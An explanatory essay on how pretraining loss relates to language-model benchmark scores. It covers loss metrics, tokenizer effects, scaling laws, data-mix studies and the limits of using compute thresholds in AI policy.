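# Does Pretraining Loss Determine What a Language Model Can Do?

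## Pretraining loss, test scores and the steps between them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its developer trains it in two stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it better predicts a very large body of text (web pages, books, code). The result is a base model, which can continue a passage in almost any style but follows instructions unreliably. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The chat assistants and coding agents in everyday use are post-trained models.

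A language model's pretraining loss, its average prediction error, falls along a smooth curve as the developer uses more computation, and researchers can forecast it before a run starts. But forecasters and regulators mostly want to know what the finished model will be able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on the most capable models, distinguishes performance on the training objective, which improves predictably with scale, from particular capabilities, which may improve or change unexpectedly. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) traces how American policy nonetheless came to define the frontier of AI by inputs such as training compute and chip performance, in part because officials can measure them.

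### What the loss measures

A tokenizer, which the developer fixes before training, cuts text into tokens: common words, fragments of rarer ones, punctuation marks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At every position in a text the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, and training pushes up the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss at one position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The pretraining loss, or cross-entropy loss, is the average of this over all T tokens of the text, in units of nats:

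L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

Suppose that after "The trawler" a model gives probability 0.1 to "left", then 0.5 to "the", then 0.02 to "harbour". The three losses are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91 nats, and their average is 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. Here it is 10, so the model is on average as unsure as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. A network that has learned nothing and gives all 50,257 tokens the same probability has a loss of ln 50,257, about 10.8 nats.

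Bits per byte divides the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes (one plain English letter or space takes one byte) and converts nats to bits. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion as

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

The three example words and the spaces before them take up 17 bytes, so the loss is 0.59 bits per byte. Tokens are somewhat shorter on average in long stretches of English. Kaplan and colleagues collected 96 GB of web text, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes per token. On such text, a loss of 2.30 nats per token would be about 0.79 bits per byte.

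A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Legal boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, so the same model has a lower loss on it. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on text from sources other than the training data, the losses differed from those on text like the training data by a roughly constant offset. Two models that each have a loss of 2.0 on their own developer's mix of text may therefore differ in skill, and a developer can lower the reported loss by adding easily predicted text to the mix.

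Tokenizers cause a second difficulty, because loss is averaged over tokens and the tokenizer determines how many tokens a passage contains. If one tokenizer cuts a passage into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even though the model predicts the passage as a whole equally well. For this reason, *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), a study of very small networks, set aside the absolute losses of the work it was recalibrating and compared only the best training settings and the exponents.

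Losses from models with different tokenizers are usually compared in bits per byte. This relies on the observation, stated in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019), that a text holds the same amount of information however it is tokenized. The measure works less well than most of the field assumed. Models that have learned nothing should get the same score, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that they don't. For a model that gives every token equal probability, bits per byte is the number of tokens per byte times the bits per token. A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, and the two changes do not cancel. Such a model scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) instead normalises each token's loss by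 the token's frequency. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, this measure's reported correlation of 0.989 with bits per byte came from a confounder and falls to 0.057 without it. They also prove that no metric can at once give only the true distribution the best score, give identical predictions identical scores and make all untrained models tie. Loss comparisons are therefore safest between models that share a tokenizer, on the same held-out text.

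### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually abbreviated FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it by counting. When the network processes one token, each of its N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That comes to 6N operations per token, and for a run over D tokens:

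C ≈ 6 × N × D

In their experiments the loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% on that law, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. A pure power law also heads for zero, which no predictor of real text can reach, and Kaplan and colleagues say that the curve must flatten eventually. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a form with a floor, which has become the usual one:

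L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

The constant e is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The term a/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and b/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as a ≈ 406.4, b ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute, but Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants above, the shortfall terms for parameters and tokens are 0.05 and 0.25 nats for Gopher, and 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla. By this estimate, Gopher would have reached a lower loss with fewer parameters and more tokens. These figures are only indicative because they extrapolate well past the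 largest model in the fit, but Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

The loss depends on how compute is split between parameters and tokens as well as on the total, and researchers have changed their minds about the best split. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommend scaling both by about 3.2. They trace much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, the plan for shrinking the training steps over a run, which the earlier study had kept the same for short and long runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately depart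 from that ratio and train a small model for far longer because it will be cheap to run.

### From compute to the score of a finished model

Researchers test models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Four links connect the compute in a training run to the benchmark score of the model that people eventually use:

1. Compute to pretraining loss.
2. Pretraining loss to downstream loss, the same average surprise taken only on the correct answers of a benchmark.
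3. Downstream loss to score, usually the share of questions that the model answers correctly.
4. Base-model score to score after post-training.

The scaling law only relates compute to pretraining loss. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and says this is why Hoffmann and colleagues also checked their conclusions on benchmarks.

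Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, explain why pretraining loss need not determine downstream loss. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the downstream loss, the model's loss on that answer. ℓ has the same form as the pretraining loss, but the pretraining loss averages over every token of every document, and losses differ between documents. A model could therefore lower its pretraining loss by improving on recipes and football reports, which are plentiful, while gaining little on organic chemistry. If nothing like the question occurs in the pretraining text, the loss on its answer depends on how well the model generalises, which may vary with factors such as its size.

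Because of the scoring rule, a model with lower downstream loss can get a lower score. Suppose one model gives the correct option of a multiple-choice question probability 0.2, each of the three wrong options 0.1, and text that isn't an option the remaining 0.5. Its loss on the answer is 1.61 nats, and it gets the point. Another model gives the correct option 0.3 and a wrong one 0.35. Its loss is lower, at 1.20 nats, but it gets no point. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct answer into three parts: the loss from answering with one of the options at all, from choosing the right option, and from spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the second part.

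They also compared models trained with 85 different tokenizers, using one 24-layer network design and the same documents in the same order. Across these models, the correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's text and the benchmark score ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics problems. A strong link would have given a correlation near −1. The correlations are weak partly because of noise, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. The models were also similar in size and training, so the result applies to small differences between tokenizers and not to the large drops in loss that come with scale.

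A training run's recipe is everything that defines it apart from its scale: the data mix (the shares of web pages, code, synthetic text and so on), the tokenizer, the architecture and the optimiser settings. Models of several sizes trained with one recipe form a model family, such as Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few shared capabilities. Its main analysis of 77 models includes only base models, because instruction tuning, a common kind of post-training, would complicate the analysis. Two families trained with the same compute can thus differ in capability even before post-training, which can add a further difference.

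### What it would mean for the curve to be stable

The loss-to-score curve gives the benchmark score to expect at each value of pretraining loss. It combines two mappings, from pretraining loss to downstream loss and from downstream loss to score. People who call this curve stable may mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that models trained with the same recipe score alike when their loss is equal, whatever their size. Du and colleagues report this for models that shared a corpus, a tokenizer and an architecture. A stronger claim is that the curve relating loss to score is the same across recipes. This could fail if one developer trained on web pages and another added a great deal of code. With loss measured on the same held-out text, all of the first developer's models might solve 20% of a set of programming problems at a loss of 2.0, while all of the second's might solve 45%.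 Loss would still predict scores within each recipe, but neither developer's curve would predict the other's scores.

The curve may not keep its shape at losses that no model has reached yet. Test scores have a maximum, so a stretch that looks straight must eventually bend. If every model so far is guessing, models of all sizes score about the same, and their scores don't show the loss at which improvement will begin.

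The fourth claim is that the loss-to-score curve is structural, which is economists' term for a relationship that stays the same after a policy changes how people behave. A curve could hold for every recipe now in use, and extrapolate well, and still not be structural, if a new rule led developers to recipes that nobody had found worth trying before. Even without a single curve for all recipes, one could still predict scores from loss under the new rule if each recipe had its own fixed curve and one knew which recipe developers would use.

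### The Lucas critique

The distinction between forecasting well and predicting the effect of a policy comes from macroeconomics. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the equations in large economic models describe decisions people make based on the policy they expect, so a new policy will change the equations. One of his examples is the investment tax credit, a tax reduction for firms that buy equipment. Estimates at the time assumed that firms took any tax change to be permanent, but a government that uses the credit against a recession intends it to be temporary so that firms buy equipment sooner. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated that switching it on would raise the desired stock of equipment by about 4.5 times as much as the usual method predicted, or somewhat less with realistic delays.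 Even if the old equations had forecast investment well for years, that would not have been evidence that they could predict the effect of the new credit.

The same mistake is easy to make with rules that limit training compute. The observed relationship between compute and capability comes from developers who could choose how much compute to buy and who picked their recipes accordingly. Using that relationship to predict what models could do under a cap assumes that developers would keep choosing in the same way. Lucas's remedy was to estimate how decisions depend on the policy, which here means estimating how recipes, post-training and use would change if compute became scarce.

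The analogy is limited because, unlike Lucas's firms, a network in training does not form expectations. If the training recipe is fixed, a statute does not change the loss reached with a given amount of compute. The critique applies to developers' choices, some of which come after pretraining. For example, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a developer could take a model trained below a compute threshold and make it as powerful as models above the threshold by using far more compute to run it.

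## Models of different size with the same loss

Pretraining loss is most likely to determine benchmark scores when a developer changes only the scale of a run and keeps the corpus, tokenizer and architecture the same. Even then, models of very different size can reach the same loss if the smaller one trains on more text. Under the scaling law fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens should reach about the same loss as one with 6 billion parameters trained on 315 billion tokens. The small model trains on over nine times as much text and needs more than twice the compute. If loss alone determines scores, the two models should score alike on any benchmark.

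### Three models followed through training

Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The training text was four parts English to one part Chinese, and about 80% of the English came from web pages and 10% from code. Since 93.4% of the documents appeared only once, the models had little chance to lower their training loss by memorising text. The researchers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, about every 43 billion tokens. They ran each checkpoint on 12 benchmarks, six in English and six Chinese counterparts, and plotted its score against its training loss.

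Du and colleagues plotted three models' benchmark scores against pretraining loss, and on every benchmark the points fell on one curve. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the models' points near a loss of 2.00 were indistinguishable. When they plotted the same scores against training compute, the models had different curves on most tasks.

The table gives the rank correlation between loss and score across the checkpoints of all three models. A value of −1 would mean that every checkpoint with a lower loss had a higher score.

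| Kind of task | English benchmark | Rank correlation | Chinese benchmark | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | TriviaQA | −0.996 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 |
| Choosing the likely next event | HellaSwag | −0.996 | ClozeT | −0.986 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.977 | C3 | −0.988 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.978 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 |
| Exam questions | MMLU | −0.804 | C-Eval | −0.831 |
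| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | −0.975 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 |

These correlations are strong, but they can't rule out an effect of size. Suppose the 32-billion model scored two points higher than the 1.5-billion model at every loss. If scores rose by 50 points over a run, that gap would barely change the ranking, and the correlation would stay close to −1. The evidence for a single curve is therefore how closely the points overlap in the plots, which Du and colleagues judged by eye. The plots can't show an overlap at the lowest losses, because only the largest model reached them.

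Checkpoints have another weakness as evidence. The learning-rate schedule lowers the loss towards the end of a run, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from a model that finished a shorter one. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models from scratch, each with its own schedule, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. The finished models also fell largely on shared curves, whatever their size and token count. But all 28 scored close to chance on MMLU, C-Eval and the two sets of word problems, so this experiment gives no evidence about those tests.

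### Why equal loss could have meant unequal skill

Because the pretraining loss is an average, two models can reach the same value and still differ on the text that matters for a test. On a corpus that is 90% ordinary web text and 10% textbooks, one model might have a loss of 1.98 on the web text and 2.18 on the textbooks, while another has 2.02 and 1.82. Both average 2.00, but the second model is far better at predicting textbooks and would probably do better in exams.

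Models of different size fall on a single curve only if they spread their improvement over the kinds of text in much the same way. They could instead reach the same loss differently, with a large model predicting rare technical material better and a small one predicting everyday prose better. The results of Du and colleagues are evidence that this mostly doesn't happen. In their experiments, the loss on the mixed corpus predicted the Chinese scores about as well as the English ones, although Chinese made up only a fifth of the text. They infer that the models learned the two languages at a similar pace.

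### The threshold near a loss of 2.2

On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and GSM8K-Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. Chance on MMLU is about 25%, because each question has four options. The rank correlation on MMLU is only −0.804 because a lower loss didn't raise the score while the models were guessing.

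Du and colleagues write the relationship as a function with a threshold η:

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here f rises as the loss L falls. This can make a skill look as though it belonged to large models only. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, the loss depends on the number of parameters N as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting this equal to η gives the size at which scores leave chance level:

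N* = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Among models trained on equal amounts of text, the skill appears at N* parameters. But a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on enough additional text, as the 1.5-billion-parameter model did.

It is unclear why these four benchmarks share a threshold. They differ in language and answer format, and RACE, which resembles MMLU in format, showed no flat stretch. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains the difference between RACE and MMLU, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer while MMLU requires broad knowledge. They also found the turning point on MMLU and C-Eval when they measured the probability of the correct option instead of counting correct answers, but researchers still dispute whether such sudden gains are real.

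The 2.2 threshold applies only to this corpus and tokenizer, which had a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. Another developer's model with a reported loss of 2.2 could be well past its own threshold or still performing at chance.

### LLaMA and Pythia

Du and colleagues also checked whether the pattern held in two published model families besides their own. Meta's LLaMA models have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and were trained without Chinese documents and with slightly different architecture and software. Du and colleagues had no checkpoints, so they read losses and scores on six question-answering and commonsense tasks off the plots in Meta's paper. For each task, most of the points lay on one trend.

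The exception was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model early in its training. At losses above 1.8, all from the first 10% of its training tokens, it scored worse than smaller LLaMA models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that Meta smoothed its curves by averaging each point with earlier ones, which distorts the beginning most, but they couldn't check this. Another possible reason is that a larger model reaches a given loss after training on less text, so its training may have covered fewer of the facts that the questions ask about. The 32-billion-parameter model in the main experiment showed no such lag, which makes the smoothing explanation somewhat more likely. Still, the 65-billion-parameter model was the largest in the whole comparison, so its size may be the reason.

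Pythia is a suite of open models with public checkpoints, so Du and colleagues could measure their loss directly. When they plotted performance against loss, the points from models of different sizes fell on one curve for all six tasks they chose. The threshold can't be confirmed with either Pythia or LLaMA, because even the largest Pythia model scores at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta published no training curves for LLaMA on those tests.

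In both checks, Du and colleagues compared models only within the same family, so the results don't show that different families share a curve.

### Repeated and paraphrased text

A developer who runs short of fresh text can train on the same documents several times, or have another model paraphrase them. A model that reaches a given loss this way may be less capable than one that reaches it on fresh text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested this on models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They drew up to 30 billion fresh tokens from Dolma-3, an open corpus, and added up to 120 billion tokens of repeated or paraphrased text. A small instruction-following model wrote the paraphrases, turning each document into questions, lists of frequently asked questions, tables or mathematics.

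They extended the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to count this additional text, D′, at a discount:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × D′)^β

In this formula, η is the value of one repeated or paraphrased token relative to a fresh one, not the threshold above. It starts near 1 and falls as the developer adds more of these tokens, so the total benefit levels off. Larger models gain less from repetition. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted constants imply that unlimited repetition could add at most the equivalent of about 19 times the original corpus in fresh tokens for a model with 14 million parameters, and about 4 times for one with 600 million.

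Qin and colleagues then plotted benchmark results against loss on held-out documents, because a model can memorise text that it sees up to 64 times. They measured accuracy on five easier benchmarks, including HellaSwag and RACE. Models this small get almost nothing right on harder ones such as GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test, so there they measured downstream loss, in bits per byte of the correct answer. In both cases the runs fell on a single curve, whatever the size of the model and whether it had trained on repeated or paraphrased text. The same held for each benchmark separately. They conclude that held-out loss is a sufficient statistic for capability, meaning that once you know it, knowing the details of the run doesn't help you predict the score.

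That is a strong conclusion to draw from plots of small models. For the hard benchmarks, the experiment tests only how pretraining loss relates to downstream loss, not what happens once models begin to get answers right. But it usefully extends the earlier result, because the curve still held after paraphrasing changed the style of the training text a good deal. The paraphrases came from the same documents, though, so the subject matter stayed the same.

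### Choosing a design by its loss

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) base a research method on what they call the perplexity–capability correspondence, the regularity that models of equal perplexity have the same capabilities when the pretraining data is held fixed. If the correspondence holds, someone can compare two network designs by finding which reaches a given loss with less compute, without testing them on benchmarks at full scale.

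The argument requires every design to follow the same curve from loss to score, but scores need not rise smoothly as loss falls. In an appendix, Lourie and colleagues show that the curve varies wildly between tasks and sometimes changes direction, so a lower loss can come with a worse score. As long as the designs share a curve, the one that reaches each loss with less compute also reaches each capability with less compute, even a capability that nobody predicted. Because the curve can be noisy, Lourie and colleagues claim only that models with equal loss have a similar spread of scores, not identical scores.

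Lourie and colleagues' test case is the placement of normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. These layers can go before each processing block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). The researchers trained between 128 and 512 versions of each design at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with randomly drawn training settings. This is feasible because one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million. On several benchmarks easy enough for such small models, including a set of grade-school science questions, scores for both designs followed the same trend when plotted against loss. Pre-norm was easier to tune and reached lower losses over the sizes they tried, which agrees with the choice the field settled on years earlier.

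The check on the correspondence is sensible but limited, because a network of 4 million parameters is too small to test on tasks such as law exams. Lourie and colleagues also warn that changing the training data breaks the correspondence. They cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) for the claim that it holds when the tokenizer changes, but *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) reports evidence against this. At 220 billion tokens of training data, a billion-parameter model that read ordinary tokens had worse bits per byte than comparable models that read raw bytes, but did better on the benchmarks.

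### Scatter around the curve

Even where loss predicts the general level of a score, individual scores fluctuate. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on the same corpus of Japanese, English and code. Scores rose over the long run, but they went up and down from one checkpoint to the next in every task category except translation. The models' answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong until late in training.

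Over the last fifth of its checkpoints, Nishida and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model had an average overall score of 47.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On multiple-choice questions alone, it averaged 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Two models with equal loss could therefore easily differ by several points on one kind of test because of when each run happened to stop. Larger models' scores did not reliably vary less. Averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints reduced the variation and, in most categories, also raised the mean score.

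Much of this noise comes from converting downstream loss into a score. When two options are nearly tied, a slight shift in probability can gain or lose the whole point. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared accuracy with loss on the answers for models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy varied considerably between checkpoints, particularly for the small models, while loss on the answers changed more smoothly. Where loss on the answers showed a clear optimum for the batch size (how many passages the model processes before each update), it agreed with the optimum for held-out loss.

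The scatter matters most when the losses are close. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained eight versions of a model on limited data, seven of them with techniques that alter the text during training to get more out of it. All seven had lower loss than the plain version and beat its average accuracy of 41.0% on five benchmarks. But the version with the lowest loss came second in accuracy, at 42.9%. Differences this small could easily be noise, and the paper uses benchmark scores only as a supporting check on the loss.

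*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a result that is harder to attribute to noise, from the development of a much larger model. The developers had used loss on held-out training documents to predict the best batch size and learning rate. To test the prediction, they trained one model with those settings and another with half the batch size and a recalculated learning rate, each on 2 trillion tokens. The second model scored slightly higher, 64.44% against 63.98%. That gap alone is weak evidence, because it is smaller than the standard deviation of the overall score that Nishida and colleagues found among late checkpoints.

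The developers then ranked their models by held-out loss and by average benchmark score, and the two rankings agreed only 42%. Agreement rose to 87% when they measured loss on selected web documents, 93% on selected benchmark data and 94% on selected code. If the benchmark scores had been mostly noise, no measure of loss should have matched them so well. The averaging problem therefore seems to explain the low figure. Among models with nearly equal loss, the loss on the whole corpus can hide differences on the text that resembles the tests. However, the developers picked the code datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks, so the 94% partly reflects that selection.

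## How the data mix shifts the curve

Qin and colleagues kept the subject matter of their training text the same, and their models stayed on one curve. Developers often change the data mix far more, such as by adding a large share of code or keeping only web pages that resemble teaching material. After such changes, whether models stay on one curve depends on how their loss on ordinary text relates to their loss on a benchmark's answers.

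### The shifted power law

A loss-to-loss relationship compares one model's losses on two different texts. The first text, x, is usually held-out text of the kind found in pretraining. The second, y, is often the correct answers of a benchmark, in which case the loss on y is the downstream loss. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that the two losses follow a shifted power law:

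L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the model's losses on the two texts. E_x and E_y are floors, the losses that would remain if a developer trained ever larger models on ever more of the same corpus. L_x − E_x is therefore the part of the loss on x that more scale could still remove. K scales the corresponding part of the loss on y, and the exponent κ sets how the curve bends. If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line. Otherwise, equal drops in the loss on x bring smaller and smaller drops on y if κ is above 1, and larger and larger ones if κ is below 1.

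The loss floors depend on the training corpus as well as on the text being predicted. A model trained only on code will keep a higher loss on everyday English than one trained on web pages, no matter how large the code model is.

Each model is one point on a plot of L_y against L_x. Small or briefly trained models have high losses on both texts, so they sit at the top right, and better models sit further down and to the left. If K, κ and the floors are the same for every model size and length of training, all the points from one recipe lie on one curve (a straight line if κ is 1). A change to the recipe that alters any of these constants puts the new models on a different curve.

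Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted the constants for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. The floor on the training corpus was 1.97. The fit gave K = 0.93, κ = 1.08 and a floor of 2.12 for HellaSwag, and K = 4.68, κ = 0.36 and a floor of 0.07 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Under these fits, lowering the pretraining loss from 2.77 to 2.57 and then to 2.37 lowers the HellaSwag loss by about 0.2 each time, while the ARC-Easy loss falls by 0.43 and then 0.53. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that the science questions resemble rare text in the corpus, which models learn to predict only when they are larger or have trained for longer.

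### Changing one factor at a time

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used this law to find which parts of a training recipe shift the line. They took the idea from research on image models, where accuracy on one set of pictures tends to predict accuracy on another. Most changes to training don't affect that relationship, which improves mainly with more diverse training data.

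They trained two network designs on three corpora. Their 417-million-parameter Llama-3 model is a transformer, the standard design, which refers back to the earlier tokens each time it predicts the next one. Their 420-million-parameter Mamba model is a state-space model, which instead carries forward a compressed summary of the earlier tokens. The corpora were FineWeb-Edu, C4 (cleaned-up web pages) and The Pile (web pages, books, academic papers and code) with copyrighted text removed. Including smaller versions of both designs and some published GPT, Llama and Mamba models, they had over 6,000 checkpoints.

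The researchers measured each model's loss on held-out text and on the correct answers of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU. Every plot showed loss on FineWeb-Edu on the horizontal axis, even for models trained on C4 or The Pile, because using each model's loss on its own training corpus would have shifted the lines for reasons unrelated to skill. The findings didn't change when they used C4 loss instead. To isolate the effect of one factor, they compared models that matched in the others.

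| Factor | Variants | Effect on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | Large |
| Tokenizer | GPT-2's (50,257 tokens), tiktoken (128,000 tokens), close variants of GPT-2's | Moderate in the preprint, generally limited in the published version |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | Very slight |
| Model size | 59 to 420 million parameters | Negligible |
| Context length (how much text the model takes in at once) | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
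| Optimiser settings | Different learning rates, schedules and weight decay | Negligible |

The line differed between corpora for both designs and at every size, with one exception. Models trained on The Pile shared a line with models trained on a version of it without duplicate documents. Removing duplicates changes how much text there is, but hardly changes what it is about. This fits the results of Qin and colleagues on repeated text.

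The small effect of architecture is more surprising, because Llama and Mamba process text so differently. It suggests that a developer can choose whichever design is cheapest to train without changing the benchmark accuracy to expect at a given loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention a possible exception from Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who gradually added layers to a network during training and found a quite different relationship between perplexity and accuracy.

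In the preprint of *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that the data and the tokenizer together determine the trend. In the version published at the 2025 ICML conference, they name only the data and list the tokenizer among the factors that generally have limited impact. The lay summary on the conference site likewise says that models trained on the same data to similar losses should perform about equally well downstream, even if their tokenizers differ. The published version is the better guide because it went through peer review.

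The tokenizer is also hard to judge with this method, because changing it changes the unit of loss on both axes. In the preprint, two versions of the GPT-2 tokenizer that differ in how they mark the beginning and end of a text gave visibly different lines, while changing three vocabulary entries made little difference. Some of the tokenizer's apparent effect may therefore come from how the loss is calculated. But *Breaking the Token Ceiling* found a gap between token and byte models, so the effect may not be "limited" for every way of splitting text.

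The evidence for architecture and size has limits too. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained were all small, and the largest was trained on about 8.4 billion tokens. Most of the points are mid-run checkpoints, which have the drawback already noted for Du and colleagues' checkpoints. The law also fits less well at the high losses of early training. Most importantly, the experiment measures downstream loss, not scores. One Mamba model never beat chance on two of the benchmarks, although its loss on their correct answers followed the law closely. The results are therefore good evidence about the second link but almost no evidence about the third.

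### Which link the corpus moves

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used larger models and a wider range of text, with the same architecture and tokenizer throughout. They trained 88 models on each of six corpora, 528 in all, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus are broad collections, Proof Pile 2 is mostly mathematical, and StarCoder is code. Each run had its own learning-rate schedule, and the researchers used only the finished models. They then trained one 3.3-billion-parameter model on each corpus, using about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, to test whether the curves extrapolated.

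The corpus changes the first link, from compute to pretraining loss, in a regular way. Code is easier to predict than web pages, so the lowest loss in the fitted curves was 0.85 nats on StarCoder and 2.17 on FineWeb. But for models of equal size and training length, a shifted power law related the losses on two corpora, with an exponent κ between 0.88 and 1.13. In the fits, the best model size also grew with compute at nearly the same rate on every corpus. Eight runs on a new corpus, combined with 88 existing runs on an old one, gave a scaling law for the new corpus almost as accurate as one from 88 new runs.

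The second link depends much more on the corpus. For a model trained on FineWeb-Edu with a HellaSwag loss of 2.60, the fitted constants let us estimate what a model of the same size would get if trained on the same number of tokens from a different corpus.

| Training corpus | HellaSwag loss at equal size and training length | Floor on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 2.59 | 2.10 |
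| FineWeb-Edu | 2.60 | 2.12 |
| SlimPajama | 2.63 | 2.08 |
| Proof Pile 2 | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| StarCoder | 3.43 | 2.48 |

The four broad corpora give nearly the same result, but models trained on mathematics or code do much worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday events. The floors also differ, so more compute would not close the gap. According to these fits, a model trained only on StarCoder could never get below 2.48, a level that a web-trained model reaches with moderate compute.

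Loss on other benchmarks also changed with the corpus. For the 3.3-billion-parameter models, the researchers measured the error from assuming that changing the corpus doesn't change downstream loss. When they started from the FineWeb-Edu model and averaged over the other five corpora, the error was 9.2% on HellaSwag, 24.8% on ARC-Easy and about 11% on the two parts of MMLU they tested. Their loss-to-loss predictions cut the HellaSwag error to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but the ARC-Easy error was still at least 10%.

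Brandfonbrener and colleagues then examined the third link by plotting each model's error rate on a benchmark against its downstream loss. The points from all six corpora fell roughly on one trend. When they plotted error against pretraining loss instead, each corpus had its own trend. They infer that the corpus affects the error rate through the downstream loss, so if you know how well a model predicts the correct answers, also knowing what it trained on helps little in predicting its error rate.

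On this account, the data mix mainly changes how pretraining loss relates to downstream loss. Adding mathematics to the training mix makes the loss on mathematical answers lower than one would expect from the pretraining loss alone, and the usual relationship between downstream loss and score still applies.

The researchers drew this conclusion by judging a plot by eye, and they warn that it may fail at high losses, for instance on HellaSwag. They also could not find a formula that fits the trend well. Small models are a weak test of the conclusion because many score near chance on hard benchmarks, and those scores will overlap whatever data the models trained on. The third link could also differ between corpora in principle, since accuracy depends partly on the wrong options. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that seemingly harmless changes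 to an experiment can completely change a benchmark's trend.

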